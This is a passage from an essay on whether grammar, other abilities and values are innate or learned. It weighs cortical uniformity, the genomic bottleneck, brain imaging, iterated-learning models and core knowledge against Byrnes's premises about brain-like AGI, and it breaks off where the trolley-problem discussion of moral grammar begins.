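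Cortical uniformity matters more to the language debate than to Byrnes, who treats it as a side issue. An algorithm that also handles vision and movement can hardly be specific to grammar. But the evidence for uniformity is too coarse to rule out small differences between areas. One area's neurons might hold information slightly longer than another's, and that difference could make grammar learnable. It would support linguistic nativism only if it served language alone.

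Byrnes's remaining argument starts from wiring that appears to be random. Several parts of the brain contain layers of many tiny neurons called granule cells, which seem to mix their inputs in many arbitrary combinations. Byrnes illustrates why this could be useful with a restaurant chain that wants to predict sales at a new site from figures such as local unemployment and grocery prices. An analyst could combine the figures at random in many ways, a few of which will be useful by luck, and then learn which combinations predict sales. Brains may work like this because neurons can easily train one layer of connections but have difficulty passing corrections back through several. If the mixing is random, the genes can't determine which cell will carry which combination, so any neurons that use the output have to learn what it means.

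This reasoning is sound wherever the wiring is random, but Byrnes isn't sure how far that extends. His experimental evidence comes from fruit flies, where genetically identical animals have different connections in the relevant layer. In mammals, many but not all areas of the cortex have granule cells of this kind. He also claims randomness only on a small scale, within clusters of dozens of cells. A neuron that received signals from a whole cluster could still get roughly the same information in every brain, and genes could then specify how it should respond.

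Byrnes says the closest match to his view in the literature is George Ellis and Mark Solms's book *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017), though they make a stronger claim than he does. They hold, on both developmental and genetic grounds, that the neocortex, which is most of the human cortex, cannot contain innate cognitive modules. In particular, they say there can be no innate device for acquiring language.

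*A hardwired neo-cortex* (Mall, 2018), a review of Ellis and Solms's book, summarises their developmental case against built-in modules. In their account, genes lay out the cortex in a "soft-wired" form. Neurons then compete to form circuits, and experience selects among them under the guidance of innate emotional systems deeper in the brain. Built-in modules, they argue, would be too rigid for an unpredictable environment and would make it hard to explain how the brain compensates for injuries. They also think the poverty of the stimulus argument ignores how much stimulation a newborn gets while bonding with its mother.

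This account shows how modules could develop without being innate, but not that innate modules are impossible. An animal can adapt to an unpredictable world with some flexible parts and some rigid ones. And the bond between mother and baby, however rich, doesn't explain how the child knows whether "himself" can refer to somebody outside the word's clause. The remaining grounds for ruling out innate modules are genetic.

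### What the genome has room for

DNA is written in four letters, so each base pair can carry at most 2 bits of information. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, which sets an upper limit on what it can store:

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 0.78 gigabytes

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, estimated how much information a complete list of the brain's connections would need. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with a thousand connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in total. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so the list requires:

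10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, even if the genome did nothing except list connections. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) puts the shortfall for the cortex alone at a factor of 100,000 to a million. By contrast, the genome of the small worm *C. elegans* can hold about 200 million bits, and a table of all the possible connections among its 302 neurons takes roughly 90,000.

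This would be a powerful argument against a universal grammar if the genes had to specify its circuit connection by connection. But a few instructions can specify a lot of wiring. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size, although Zador notes that a brain wired this way wouldn't be very interesting.

A universal grammar could also be short. Mollica and Piantadosi roughly estimated that English speakers have learned 697 bits of information about syntax. A hundred times that amount would take up about one part in 90,000 of the genome's capacity. By their estimate, everything people learn about English, including vocabulary, would take up 0.2 per cent. Nobody thinks that English vocabulary is innate, but the comparison shows that the genome has enough room for a universal grammar.

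These figures probably understate the nativist's difficulty, because the length of a rule depends on the notation. Linguists can write "clause" and "subject", but genes can only affect things like which proteins a cell makes, where its fibres grow and when its connections strengthen. Nobody knows how much genetic information it would take to express a rule of grammar in those terms. To build in the clause rule for reflexives, the genes would also have to ensure that some neurons came to represent clauses and that the rule applied to those neurons. A tendency to group things into units inside larger units might be easier to encode, but it would also be more likely to help with things besides language.

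Modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago, so evolution may have had little time to add language. Zador infers that language and reason may have been fairly easy to add once the rest of the brain was in place. He also says there is no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks. These points count against an elaborate universal grammar more than the size of the genome does, but a small change to an existing mechanism could still have been specific to language.

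### What can pass through the genomic bottleneck

Zador named the mismatch between the genome and the brain's wiring the *genomic bottleneck*. Ellis and Solms take much the same facts to rule out innate modules, but Zador concludes from them that most animal behaviour is innate. Colts walk within hours of birth, spiders are born ready to hunt, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig the same kind of burrow as their biological parents. He argues that genes encode compact rules for wiring the brain, and that the resulting structure serves as scaffolding for fast learning. As a possible example, he mentions Broca's and Wernicke's areas, two regions of the cortex long associated with language, whose innate circuits may help children learn syntax and vocabulary quickly.

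Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as a single system and never considers that the cortex might differ drastically from the brainstem. This objection weakens much of Zador's evidence, because spiders have no cortex, and when a mouse runs from a bird overhead, the brainstem can handle the whole reaction.

Not all of Zador's examples fit this objection. Byrnes counts the hippocampus as part of the cortex, and its cells begin to form a map as soon as rat pups first explore outside the nest, with each cell active in a particular place. Byrnes could reply that only the format of the map is innate and that the animal has to learn every actual map, which is also how Zador describes it. This is a good reply for the hippocampus, but if he said the same about language, he would concede most of what nativists want, because by universal grammar they more or less mean an innate format for grammars,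 with each particular grammar learned.

Shuvaev and colleagues, who include Zador, tried to find compact rules that encode innate abilities, using an artificial network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had about 600,000 connection weights, and a smaller network with about 2,000 weights served as its genome. Each neuron in the large network had a label of ones and zeros, loosely modelled on the molecules that help real neurons find one another. The small network used the labels of any two neurons to calculate how strong the connection between them should be.

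The researchers trained the large network for a few steps, then trained the small one, which served as its genome, to reproduce the resulting weights. They used this imperfect reproduction as the large network's new starting point and repeated the cycle many times. Eventually, the genome could generate a large network that recognised 94 per cent of new digits before any training, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and about 98 per cent after ordinary training. A genome less than a third as large still produced a network that got 79 per cent right. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights among the connections, the score fell to chance, so the genome must have specified more than a good overall mix of strong and weak connections.

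This network doesn't learn from scratch, because it is useful before it has learned anything. The result counts against the claim that genomes are too small for innate content. But the cortex would need compression by a factor of 100,000 or more, compared with 322 here, and acquiring a grammar is much harder than recognising digits. The researchers also found the genome by gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, which they don't offer as a realistic model of evolution.

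*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extended the approach to recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself, and found that heavily compressed networks performed as well as directly trained ones on both tasks it used. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the genome specifies a range of likely strengths for each connection and chance determines the actual strength. If brains develop this way, their wiring can be partly random and still carry innate content, and Byrnes's argument from random wiring would apply only where the randomness is great enough to destroy that content.

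A tight bottleneck might still favour general abilities over specialised ones. Zador suggests that it selects generic wiring rules, which are likely to work in new situations, and he points out that the visual and auditory parts of the cortex have quite similar wiring. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) likewise predicts reusable modules instead of circuits hard-coded for one task. If so, the genome is unlikely to contain a language-specific module. But a bottleneck doesn't always favour general abilities. When Shuvaev and colleagues trained the compressed network from the digit experiment to recognise pictures of clothing, it learned somewhat more slowly than a network with random weights, as though it first had to forget the digits. They report that compression did help with new tasks when the original problem was more complex. So whether evolution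 would have arrived at a general bias or a grammatical one depends on what it was selecting for, which the size of the genome doesn't determine.

### What brain scans can and cannot show

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suggestive, But Inconclusive, Lines of Research into Nativism* reviews more direct attempts to find a biological basis for language. It gives little weight to FOXP2, once popularly called the language gene, because the gene also seems to help develop the heart, lungs and digestive system, and people with a defective copy have difficulties beyond language.

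Imaging has produced clearer findings. In 2011, Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues found regions of the cortex that respond to language but not to mental arithmetic or to tasks that tax general working memory. Earlier scans had seemed to show that no region was devoted to language, even though patients with brain damage could lose language and keep other abilities. Laurence and Margolis attribute this conflict to how the earlier studies chose which regions to examine. Unlike Fedorenko's study, they ignored differences in anatomy between people.

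In a 2024 review, Fedorenko, Anna Ivanova and Tamar Regev argue that these regions form a single *language network*. The network is active when people speak, listen, read and write, and it is distinct from the systems for thought, perception and controlling movement. Almost any use of language activates the whole network, which counts against Angela Friederici's older proposal that one small part of Broca's area handles syntax. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the network responds to reading and writing, which nobody thinks are innate.

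Nativists and empiricists would both expect to find the language network in adults. Empiricists would expect it because adults have practised language for decades, and practice can produce specialised regions. Annette Karmiloff-Smith and others have long argued that modules may result from development rather than precede it.

An imaging experiment by Musso and colleagues (2003) bears more closely on universal grammar. They scanned people who were learning rules from an unfamiliar language. Rules from real languages such as Japanese activated Broca's area, while invented rules that ignored phrase structure activated regions for general problem-solving. Musso and colleagues took this to support Chomsky's approach. But everyone in the experiment already spoke a language whose rules depend on phrases, so Broca's area may have responded to rules of a familiar kind. Brain scans also can't yet detect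 anything as specific as the clause rule. At best they suggest where the brain processes syntax.

Infants have not had decades of practice with language, but learning could still explain what their scans show. Even if a three-month-old's brain responded to speech in the same places as an adult's, the infant would already have spent those 4 million waking seconds among people who talk. These regions could also receive speech early because of how they connect to the ears, without containing any knowledge of grammar. To support universal grammar, a scan would have to show that an infant's brain treats possible and impossible rules differently before experience could have taught it the difference.

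The brain can devote the same place to a skill in everybody without any innate knowledge of that skill, so location proves little about whether the skill is innate. The best evidence comes from reading. When literate people read, a spot on the lower left side of the brain, called the visual word form area, becomes active. Laurence and Margolis cite a finding that its location varies by only a few millimetres between people, whatever language they read. Yet writing was invented far too recently for humans to have evolved a region for it.

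Laurence and Margolis accept this and still think the case supports a broadly nativist view. They argue that the region must have an innate structure and connections that make it unusually well suited to recognising letters, and that people have gradually shaped writing to suit the region. This is plausible, but the innate structure it requires evolved for something other than reading. If the language network gets its location in the same way, the innate structure behind it needn't be specific to language either.

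### How flexible the cortex is

Empiricists often appeal to experiments in which one part of the cortex takes over the work of another. In the best known, researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, which normally handles hearing. The auditory cortex developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the adult animals could approach objects they could detect only by sight. People who have been blind since early childhood use their visual cortex to read Braille. When researchers briefly disrupt this area with a magnetic pulse, these people have trouble identifying the letters, but the same pulse has no effect on sighted people doing similar tasks by touch.

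Steven Pinker replied to the ferret experiment in 2002. According to Laurence and Margolis, he thinks it is risky to draw conclusions about the whole cortex from one small area, and he suggests that hearing and vision involve similar calculations. The brain may process a difference in pitch like a difference in position, and a sudden change of pitch like a movement. Laurence and Margolis add that the ferrets' auditory cortex didn't develop the further regions that normally work out an object's shape or speed, and that its overall wiring hardly changed.

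Pinker's suggestion may help his opponents as much as it helps him, because believers in cortical uniformity also think that one kind of calculation serves both hearing and vision. They claim that it serves language too, but the ferret experiments can't provide evidence about that.

Another nativist, the psychologist Gary Marcus, argues that experience mostly tunes and maintains the brain's layout and does little to create it. In support, Laurence and Margolis describe mice that Verhage and colleagues studied in 2000. A mutation stopped the mice's neurons from releasing any neurotransmitter, so no signals could cross their synapses. Their brains still looked almost the same at birth as those of normal littermates, with the usual layers in the cortex and bundles of fibres that had grown to the right places. The experiment shows that a brain can build its large-scale structure without experience,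 but Byrnes already counts that structure as innate architecture. The mice died at birth, so nobody could find out whether their cortex could do anything useful.

Laurence and Margolis base their own case mainly on people who have been blind from birth or early childhood. If a region's job depended on its input, then the visual cortex of a blind person ought to take on different jobs. In one study, blind people heard piano chords from various directions and had to judge either whether two chords were the same or whether they came from the same place. The judgements of place produced more activity in the part of the visual cortex that sighted people use to locate things by eye. In another study, blind and sighted people heard the names of animals and artefacts and judged their size. In both groups, animals and artefacts activated the same separate parts of the visual cortex, although some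 of the participants had never seen an animal or a tool. (Early brain damage gives each side something to cite, since one boy who lost his left hemisphere at two and a half regained near-normal language in the corresponding areas of the right, while another, injured at one day old, never acquired normal knowledge of living things.)

These findings are strong evidence against a cortex in which any part could do any job equally well, but Byrnes doesn't believe in such a cortex. He allows that genes determine how each region connects to the others, and these connections could explain the result with the chords. A region that receives information about position from several senses, and sends its output to regions that control reaching, could learn to represent position whether or not the eyes work. The result with animals and artefacts is harder to explain this way. Perhaps the region for artefacts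 is better connected to the areas that control the hands. But the more closely the innate connections have to match what the child will later learn, the harder it is to call the cortex's biases modest.

The same applies to language. The language network may form where it does because that part of the cortex has good connections to hearing, to the muscles used in speech, and to memory, all of which have other uses. In that case, the human cortex could well be the general learner that the third premise describes. But if the network's connections also favour rules about clauses and subjects over rules about word positions, and this bias helps only with language, then linguistic nativism is true, even if no neuron in the network does anything useful until the child has heard people talk. The adult network would be the same in both cases.

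## From language to the rest of a brain-like AGI's abilities

According to the fourth premise, what holds for language holds for other abilities. If a child can learn grammar with a general learner and modest biases, then presumably she can learn to catch a ball or find her way home in the same way, and so could a brain-like AGI. The main objection is that language may be unusually easy to learn, because everyone who passes on a language had to learn it first, so whatever people find hard to learn tends to drop out of it. The way a ball moves does not change to suit the people learning to catch it.

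### How a language comes to fit its learners

In *Language Acquisition Meets Language Evolution*, Chater and Christiansen (2010) agree with nativists that children's guesses about grammar are right far more often than chance would allow. Nativists explain this by saying the brain adapted to language, but Chater and Christiansen think language adapted to the brain. Each generation keeps the constructions it can easily learn and use and loses or alters the others, so the surviving language is one that children are good at guessing.

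On their account, the pressures on language come mostly from abilities that people also use for other things. A mouth produces one sound at a time, so speakers have to put their messages in order. Listeners quickly forget exact sounds, so they have to interpret a sentence as they hear it. The way people think shapes what their words mean, and habits of conversation can become rules of grammar.

Chater and Christiansen apply this to reflexives, using a suggestion by the linguist William O'Grady. In "That John enjoyed himself amazed him", a listener who reaches "himself" immediately links it to John and closes off that part of the sentence. By the second pronoun, a reflexive can no longer refer to John, so the speaker has to say "him". The clause rule would then come from a general habit of resolving ambiguities as early as possible, which may also apply in vision. This is a promising explanation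 of the English rule, but Mandarin *ziji* doesn't follow that rule, so the habit can be only one influence among several.

They also argue that an innate grammar could hardly have evolved. Its principles are supposed to be arbitrary, like the settings two computers use to communicate, which can be anything as long as they match. As human groups spread across the world and their languages diverged, each group should have evolved a grammar to suit its own language. Yet any infant can learn any language. Natural selection should also have favoured the superficial features of particular languages over abstract principles. Above all, languages change much faster than genes. Welsh, Hindi and Armenian grew apart within about 10,000 years. A gene that made one set of conventions easier to learn would lose its advantage long before it could spread.

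The argument from rapid change works well against genes for conventions that vary, but less well against genes for a feature that every language has always had, such as phrases inside phrases. Chater and Christiansen accept that genes may have adapted to stable, useful features of communication, for example by enlarging memory. They also reject the idea that universal grammar arose by chance, because a complex working system is extremely unlikely to appear in one step. This objection is persuasive against a grammar with many principles, but much less so against Chomsky's Merge, which is a single operation.

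Some nativists reject the cultural explanation. *Cartography*, a 2022 article, disputes the linguist Martin Haspelmath's view that languages resemble one another because separate cultures arrived at similar solutions. It defends innate building blocks, such as grammatical categories, but acknowledges that linguists in Chomsky's tradition agree on little about what is innate. Until they agree on more, it will be hard to find a shared feature of languages that only one side can explain.

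### Iterated learning

The linguist Simon Kirby turned the idea of cultural adaptation into a model called *iterated learning*. One learner hears some utterances, guesses which language they came from, and produces new utterances for the next learner, who does the same. A small example shows how much this process can amplify a weak bias.

Suppose there are only two possible languages, A and B. Every learner starts with odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, in favour of A, and hears two utterances from one speaker in the previous generation. Each utterance sounds like the speaker's language 90 per cent of the time and like the other language 10 per cent of the time, so one that sounds like A multiplies the odds in favour of A by 9, and one that sounds like B divides them by 9. The learner then adopts whichever language is more likely.

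| What she hears | Odds in favour of A | Her choice | Chance of this from an A speaker | Chance of this from a B speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two that sound like A | 121.5 | A | 81% | 1% |
| One of each | 1.5 | A | 18% | 18% |
| Two that sound like B | 0.019 | B | 1% | 81% |

A learner with an A-speaking teacher switches to B only 1 per cent of the time, but one with a B-speaking teacher switches to A 19 per cent of the time. After many generations, the switches in the two directions balance. If p is the share of learners who speak A, then:

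p × 0.01 = (1 − p) × 0.19, so p = 0.19 / 0.20 = 0.95

A 60 to 40 preference for A eventually leads to 95 per cent of people speaking A, even if the first speaker used B. In that case, the chance that a learner speaks A is 19 per cent after one generation, 64 per cent after five and 85 per cent after ten.

The mathematics comes from *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007). *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths, 2007) applies it to nativism and concludes that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases into strong universals. So if nearly all languages share a feature, it doesn't follow that children are born with a strong expectation of it.

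The strength of the bias hardly matters in this example, because the preference for A decides the outcome only when the two utterances conflict, and any preference is enough to break a tie. A learner who began by giving A a 51 per cent chance would produce the same 95 per cent as one who began at 98. Kirby and colleagues point out that natural selection may therefore not act on the strength of a bias. If a weak bias already leads to the same languages as a strong one, a gene that strengthens it brings no benefit, so even a feature that all languages share might never become firmly innate.

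But the result depends on how learners choose. Suppose that a learner who thinks A is 60 per cent likely adopts it 60 per cent of the time, instead of always. Griffiths and Kalish call this sampling, and they prove that the languages of such learners eventually match the prior exactly, however much each learner hears. In the example, A would settle at 60 per cent, so culture would not magnify the learners' bias. This happens because each new learner's bias affects the language again, while the effect of any particular utterance fades after a few generations.

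It isn't obvious which kind of learner people are. Griffiths and Kalish cite plenty of evidence that people's choices often follow the probabilities, as sampling requires. But picking the likelier language gives a learner the best chance of matching the person she is listening to. The example also depends on each learner hearing two utterances. If each heard three, there would be no ties, the majority would always decide, and A and B would end up equally common. A weak bias gets magnified only if the evidence often leaves learners undecided. That is plausible for real speech, since most sentences fit many grammars.

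Sampling would do less damage to the empiricist's case than it first appears to. For 95 per cent of sampling learners to speak A, they would need prior odds of 19 to 1 in its favour, or 4.2 bits. A feature shared by 999 languages in 1,000 would need a bias of about 10 bits. Seventeen sentences would cancel that bias at the 0.58 bits per sentence in the earlier example with a narrow and a wide grammar, so it is still weak compared with a rule that no evidence can overturn. We also couldn't tell from its strength whether it was specific to language.

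### What the models and experiments add

*Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, an earlier conference paper by Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths with almost the same title, modelled a slightly richer case. Each language had four meanings, and each meaning belonged to one of four classes, much as verbs belong to classes that form the past tense differently. Of the 256 possible languages, only four were completely regular, with every meaning in the same class. The learners' mild preference for regularity gave these four languages a combined prior of 2.3 per cent. When learners chose the most probable language after hearing ten examples each, the regular languages rose to 58 per cent, and with only three examples they rose to 84 per cent. Hearing fewer examples made the languages more regular because an irregular form survives only if the next learner hears it, whereas she can work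 out a regular one from other examples.

The model also predicts where irregular forms should survive. When Dowman and colleagues made some meanings more common than others, the irregular forms were concentrated among the common ones. In English, too, the ten most common verbs are all irregular in the past tense. This match supports the cultural account better than the percentages do, because an innate preference for regularity wouldn't by itself explain it. But regularity is a broad property, useful in any domain, and nobody has yet derived the rule about Selim and his bike from a model like this one.

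Ease of learning can't be the only pressure on language, or people would use one word for everything. In *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, a survey of twenty years of this work, Kirby describes systematic structure as a compromise between the demands of learning and use. His theory still requires something innate. Bowling (2017) notes in *The continuing legacy of nature versus nurture in biolinguistics* that it assumes people are disposed to share their thoughts and to learn new signals. Bowling objects that Kirby nevertheless treats culture and biology as separate causes, when each has influenced the other.

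*Compositionality and Systematicity Emerge from Iterated Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, published in 2026 in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, examines what kind of learner can produce such structure. A language is compositional if the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts, so anyone who understands "red ball" and "blue car" also understands "red car". Devon Jarvis of Wits University in Johannesburg and his three co-authors had generations of networks learn from one another. Compositional structure emerged only when the networks had enough layers and the language was complex enough, according to the South African news site TechCentral.

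The networks were linear, meaning each layer only multiplies and adds. A stack of such layers can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't, so extra layers change only how the network learns. Depth was therefore acting as an inductive bias unrelated to grammar. The press accounts also connect the result to the way large language models improve with size, which seems premature because the study didn't test any of those models.

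Other researchers have run iterated learning with large language models. In *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias* (2025), Gemini and Llama models learned invented systems of colour names from examples and passed them on to the next simulated generation. Random systems gradually became more efficient, as they do when people pass them on. The result fits the idea that people and networks share a general bias towards compression. But the models had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing about colour, so they may have learned the bias from it.

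### Coordinating with people and learning about nature

If languages fit their learners because learners shaped them, success with language may not carry over to subjects that people didn't shape. Chater and Christiansen distinguish learning to do what other people do (C-induction) from learning how the natural world works (N-induction). A child learning to signal "yes" has to find out what her neighbours do. People nod in Northern Europe, but in Greece nodding means "no", and neither custom is more correct. To catch a ball, she has to predict its path correctly, whatever her neighbours think.

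The paper's example is the sequence 1, 2, 3. If it came from a natural process, the next number could be almost anything. But if the task is to give the same answer as other people, 4 is a very safe guess. Similarly, Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't confer, and many chose noon at Grand Central Station. A shared bias, even an arbitrary one, is an advantage when the aim is to agree, but it may still be wrong when the aim is to predict nature.

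Chater and Christiansen conclude that coordination is "dramatically easier". They are right that shared biases help a child with whatever all languages have in common, but those biases don't help her decide whether a nod means "yes" or "no", or whether to follow the English or Mandarin rules for reflexives. For these she needs evidence, and she has to match what the adults around her already do, not just settle on something natural.

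Children can also learn more easily from their mistakes about the physical world than from their mistakes about grammar. A child who misjudges a ball drops it, whereas a child with the loose rule for reflexives may never hear anything that contradicts it. The subset problem hardly arises when a learner can act and see what happens, and a child can run hundreds of small experiments in an afternoon. Everyday physics is therefore harder to learn than grammar in what it requires the child to work out, but the evidence is much better, and nobody has worked out how far the better evidence makes up for the added difficulty.

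People's beliefs about nature can also drift if nobody checks them. *Iterated Learning* (2007) reports an experiment in which each participant learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. As Griffiths and Kalish's mathematics predicts, the answers came to reflect the participants' own biases. If each participant had learned from the original data instead, the data could have corrected them. Beliefs about the physical world that people pass on by word of mouth may therefore behave more like a language than like the science of physics.

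Given Chater and Christiansen's distinction, it doesn't follow from language being mainly learned that other abilities are too. Evolution could well have built in knowledge of nature, since objects have behaved the same way for hundreds of millions of years. In a table they call somewhat speculative, they classify language as mainly learned, and low-level perception, motor control and "perhaps" basic physics as mainly innate. Someone could accept everything they say about grammar and still expect a brain-like AGI to need a good deal of built-in knowledge of physics.

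### Core knowledge and quantum mechanics

The best-known candidates for such built-in knowledge come from the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who proposes that infants have several innate systems of *core knowledge*, including systems for objects, number and agents. The system for objects would lead an infant to expect a ball to hold together, move along a continuous path, and keep existing behind a screen. The system for number would let her tell larger groups from smaller ones, and the system for agents would lead her to see a reaching hand as pursuing a goal. Much of the evidence comes from how long infants look at events that ought to surprise them.

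Byrnes's doubts about infant studies apply here too, since a three-month-old may already have learned that things hold together and don't vanish. If newborns have a sense of number, he can attribute it to the brainstem. That would preserve his hypothesis about the cortex, but a designer would still have to build whatever the brainstem supplies. That part could be quite simple, such as a tendency to look at things that move by themselves, which would give the cortex plenty of practice with agents.

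In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes gives a different reason for thinking that the cortex relies on general principles. Human brains invented quantum mechanics, which resembles nothing in the environment where they evolved. He can imagine how a learner might do this starting from assumptions such as that patterns tend to recur and that things are made of other things, but not how it would do so with a complicated collection of special-purpose tricks.

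People's ability to do quantum mechanics is a strong argument that they have *some* powerful general ability, because evolution can't have prepared anyone for electrons. But it doesn't rule out innate specialised systems as well. A physicist might use a general learner to invent quantum mechanics and an innate object system to perceive everyday objects. The general learner may also have needed the specialised systems to get started, since a child with no grasp of objects or number would struggle to learn physics. Many people find quantum mechanics bizarre because its particles don't behave like balls, but they could have got that expectation from either an innate bias about objects or a lifetime of handling them.

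No single brain invented the theory without help, either. Its inventors had inherited algebra, calculus and several centuries of measurements. Cultural transmission had made the mathematics easier to learn, and experiments checked its conclusions against nature. The example therefore shows what a general learner can do after a good education. That may be all a designer needs to know if the AGI has access to the same libraries, but it doesn't show how much innate help the learner needs before it can read them.

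The fourth premise therefore doesn't follow from the facts about language, though it may still be true. The better evidence for it comes from elsewhere, including the apparent uniformity of the cortex, the range of tasks that one kind of artificial network can learn, and people's success in subjects that evolution can't have prepared them for. Objects, number and agents remain the most likely exceptions.

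### What a designer would have to supply

The debate about language could be settled in favor of a detailed innate grammar, modest general biases, or almost no biases. Every learner needs some biases, so the last answer means that an ordinary learning algorithm is enough, without biases chosen to suit language. The table compares what each answer would mean for how the builders of a brain-like AGI handle language.

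| Answer | Engineering effort | Data needed | What designers could predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed innate grammar | High, unless extra data can replace the grammar | About a child's amount | The general form of any human language it learns |
| Modest general biases | Small to write down, hard to identify | About a child's amount, if the biases match people's | Which patterns it will try first |
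| Almost no biases | Low | On present evidence, much more than a child's amount | Little without studying the data and the trained system |

To build in a grammar, a designer would first have to know what that grammar is, and linguists don't agree about that. She would then have to connect notions such as "clause" to a network that had not yet formed them. Byrnes suggests copying the brain's more complicated settings from the neuroscience literature instead of reinventing them. That might work for the wiring between regions, but current methods can't find a rule of grammar in the cortex, so a designer can't yet copy one.

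She could also leave the grammar out and train on more text. Large language models are fluent without a built-in grammar, so nativism could be true of children and still impose no requirement on machines. The resulting AGI would be less like a brain in this respect, but few users would mind. She would have a bigger problem if innate grammar turned out to be typical of human abilities, and people had similar systems for objects, number and agents. She would then need a substitute for each, and recorded text is a poor substitute for handling objects.

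Byrnes expects that much of the cortex's innate complexity is unnecessary for intelligence and may only speed up learning. He points out that some infants recover fully from brain damage and that some adults live independently without a cerebellum. The adults are good evidence that an AGI could do without a cerebellum. The infants are weaker evidence, because the tissue that takes over may have the same innate biases as the tissue they lost. Faster learning may also be a large benefit, and the two sides of the language debate disagree mostly about the speed of learning.

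If modest biases are enough, the hard part is finding the right ones. None of the three that Xiulin Yang's team tried reliably closed the gap with children, and the cultural account suggests a reason. English has adapted to people, who hear each sentence once and soon forget its wording. A learner with different biases, such as a transformer, doesn't benefit from that fit, so learning English is more like learning about nature, which hasn't adapted to its learners. Cultural evolution may therefore have reduced what genes had to supply while making it *more* useful for an AGI's designer to copy human biases, whatever they are.

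Byrnes thinks it could take less than 5 years, or 100, to understand the learning parts of the brain well enough to build them. If researchers also had to reverse-engineer a detailed innate grammar, a faithful copy of the brain would take longer.

The AGIs implied by the three answers would differ less in predictability than they appear to in the table. Even a child with a rich innate grammar has to learn the meanings of tens of thousands of words and nearly everything she will say with them. An AGI built the same way would still have a vast, unlabelled world-model, and its designers could predict little of what it would do from knowing how it formed questions. Innate concepts of objects and agents would be more useful, since the designers would at least know where to find the concept of a person.

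Programmers could wait and label what an AGI has learned, but Byrnes warns against relying on this. Some of it may be impossible to describe, like the tricks of a charismatic salesperson. Each learned entry may need careful study, and there will be millions of them, which will keep changing while the system runs. A company that kept stopping its AGI for inspection might also lose out to a less careful competitor. These difficulties apply to any system whose knowledge is mostly learned, whether or not grammar is innate.

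When AGIs learn from one another, iterated learning could also amplify small biases. In the worked example, a preference too slight to notice in one learner dominated after twenty generations, and copies of an AGI could get through twenty generations quickly. If their biases differed slightly from ours, they might develop very different conventions among themselves, and tests of a single system could easily miss this. Their beliefs about physics would be less likely to drift, as long as they kept doing experiments.

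### Whether abundant data makes human biases unnecessary

For ordinary language, abundant data has already replaced much of the need for built-in knowledge. In the earlier example, a learner without a ready-made notion of "clause" needed nearly 3,500 more reflexives. That could seriously delay a child, but a machine that reads trillions of words would encounter that many almost immediately.

Byrnes doesn't think it will be hard to give a brain-like AGI enough experience either. He guesses that, with the right learning algorithm and reward function, a young AGI could reach superhuman ability in a minimal training environment where it can move around and stack blocks in existing simulations and has two-way access to the whole internet, especially YouTube. He isn't claiming that the result would be safe. The blocks would let the AGI learn about nature by acting, and the internet would let it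 learn from people.

One may object that this relies heavily on other people's work. Clever children may teach themselves algebra, but they have all learned a language from somebody, and there is no known case of a brilliant feral child. The first humans to develop language may have needed centuries or millennia to do so. Byrnes replies that children who grow up together without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children did in Nicaragua. Chater and Christiansen estimate that this took less than three decades, which is about one generation of parents but many successive intakes of schoolchildren.

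The Nicaraguan children had whatever innate grammar or general biases people have, and they wanted to talk to one another. A group of AGIs with the same traits might invent a language too, but if their designer had left out some of those traits because text could replace them, the group might fail where no text existed. In practice an AGI won't need to invent language, but its makers will want it to invent other things that aren't on the internet yet.

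Human biases, or better ones, would matter most when evidence is scarce, because the learner would have to rely on them to choose between explanations. More text about known diseases won't necessarily reveal how an unknown one works, and a scientist with four puzzling results has to decide which explanation to try first. A machine that can run its own experiments may collect more evidence, but some experiments take years, and some mistakes are too harmful to make even once.

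An AGI trained on the internet might acquire many human biases even if its designers did not build them in. People wrote nearly all of the text and made most of the videos, and both reflect what people notice, remember and find simple. The language models that made colour names more efficient may have learned to do so from such material.

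## Whether morality is learned the way language is

The fifth premise is that what holds for language holds for values too. This is a bigger step than the fourth, because speaking and catching a ball are both abilities, whereas a person's values are what she cares about. But some philosophers and psychologists have already linked morality to language, arguing that people have an innate faculty for moral judgement modelled on Chomsky's account of grammar. If their analogy is sound, evidence against innate grammar should count against innate morality as well.

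### A grammar of right and wrong

The philosopher John Rawls compared morality to language in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Speakers can tell whether a sentence is grammatical without being able to state the rule, and Rawls thought a sense of justice might work similarly. He met much criticism and never developed the idea, but Susan Dwyer, John Mikhail and Marc Hauser took it up from the late 1990s.

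Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) start from the argument that a child doesn't know before birth which language she will learn, and may learn two, so she needs principles that fit any language. In the moral version, all children start with the same principles, and their community settles details such as whom it is acceptable to harm. Mikhail's 2007 article *Universal moral grammar* explicitly borrows its concepts and models from Chomsky's programme.

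The standard evidence comes from two stories about a runaway trolley. In one, a bystander can save five people by switching the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, he can save the five only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. In an online survey that Hauser, Mikhail and three colleagues published in 2007, 85 per cent of people approved of a version of the switch case, but only 12 per cent approved of the push.

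Mikhail explains the difference by supposing that people analyse the stories unconsciously, much as they analyse a sentence:

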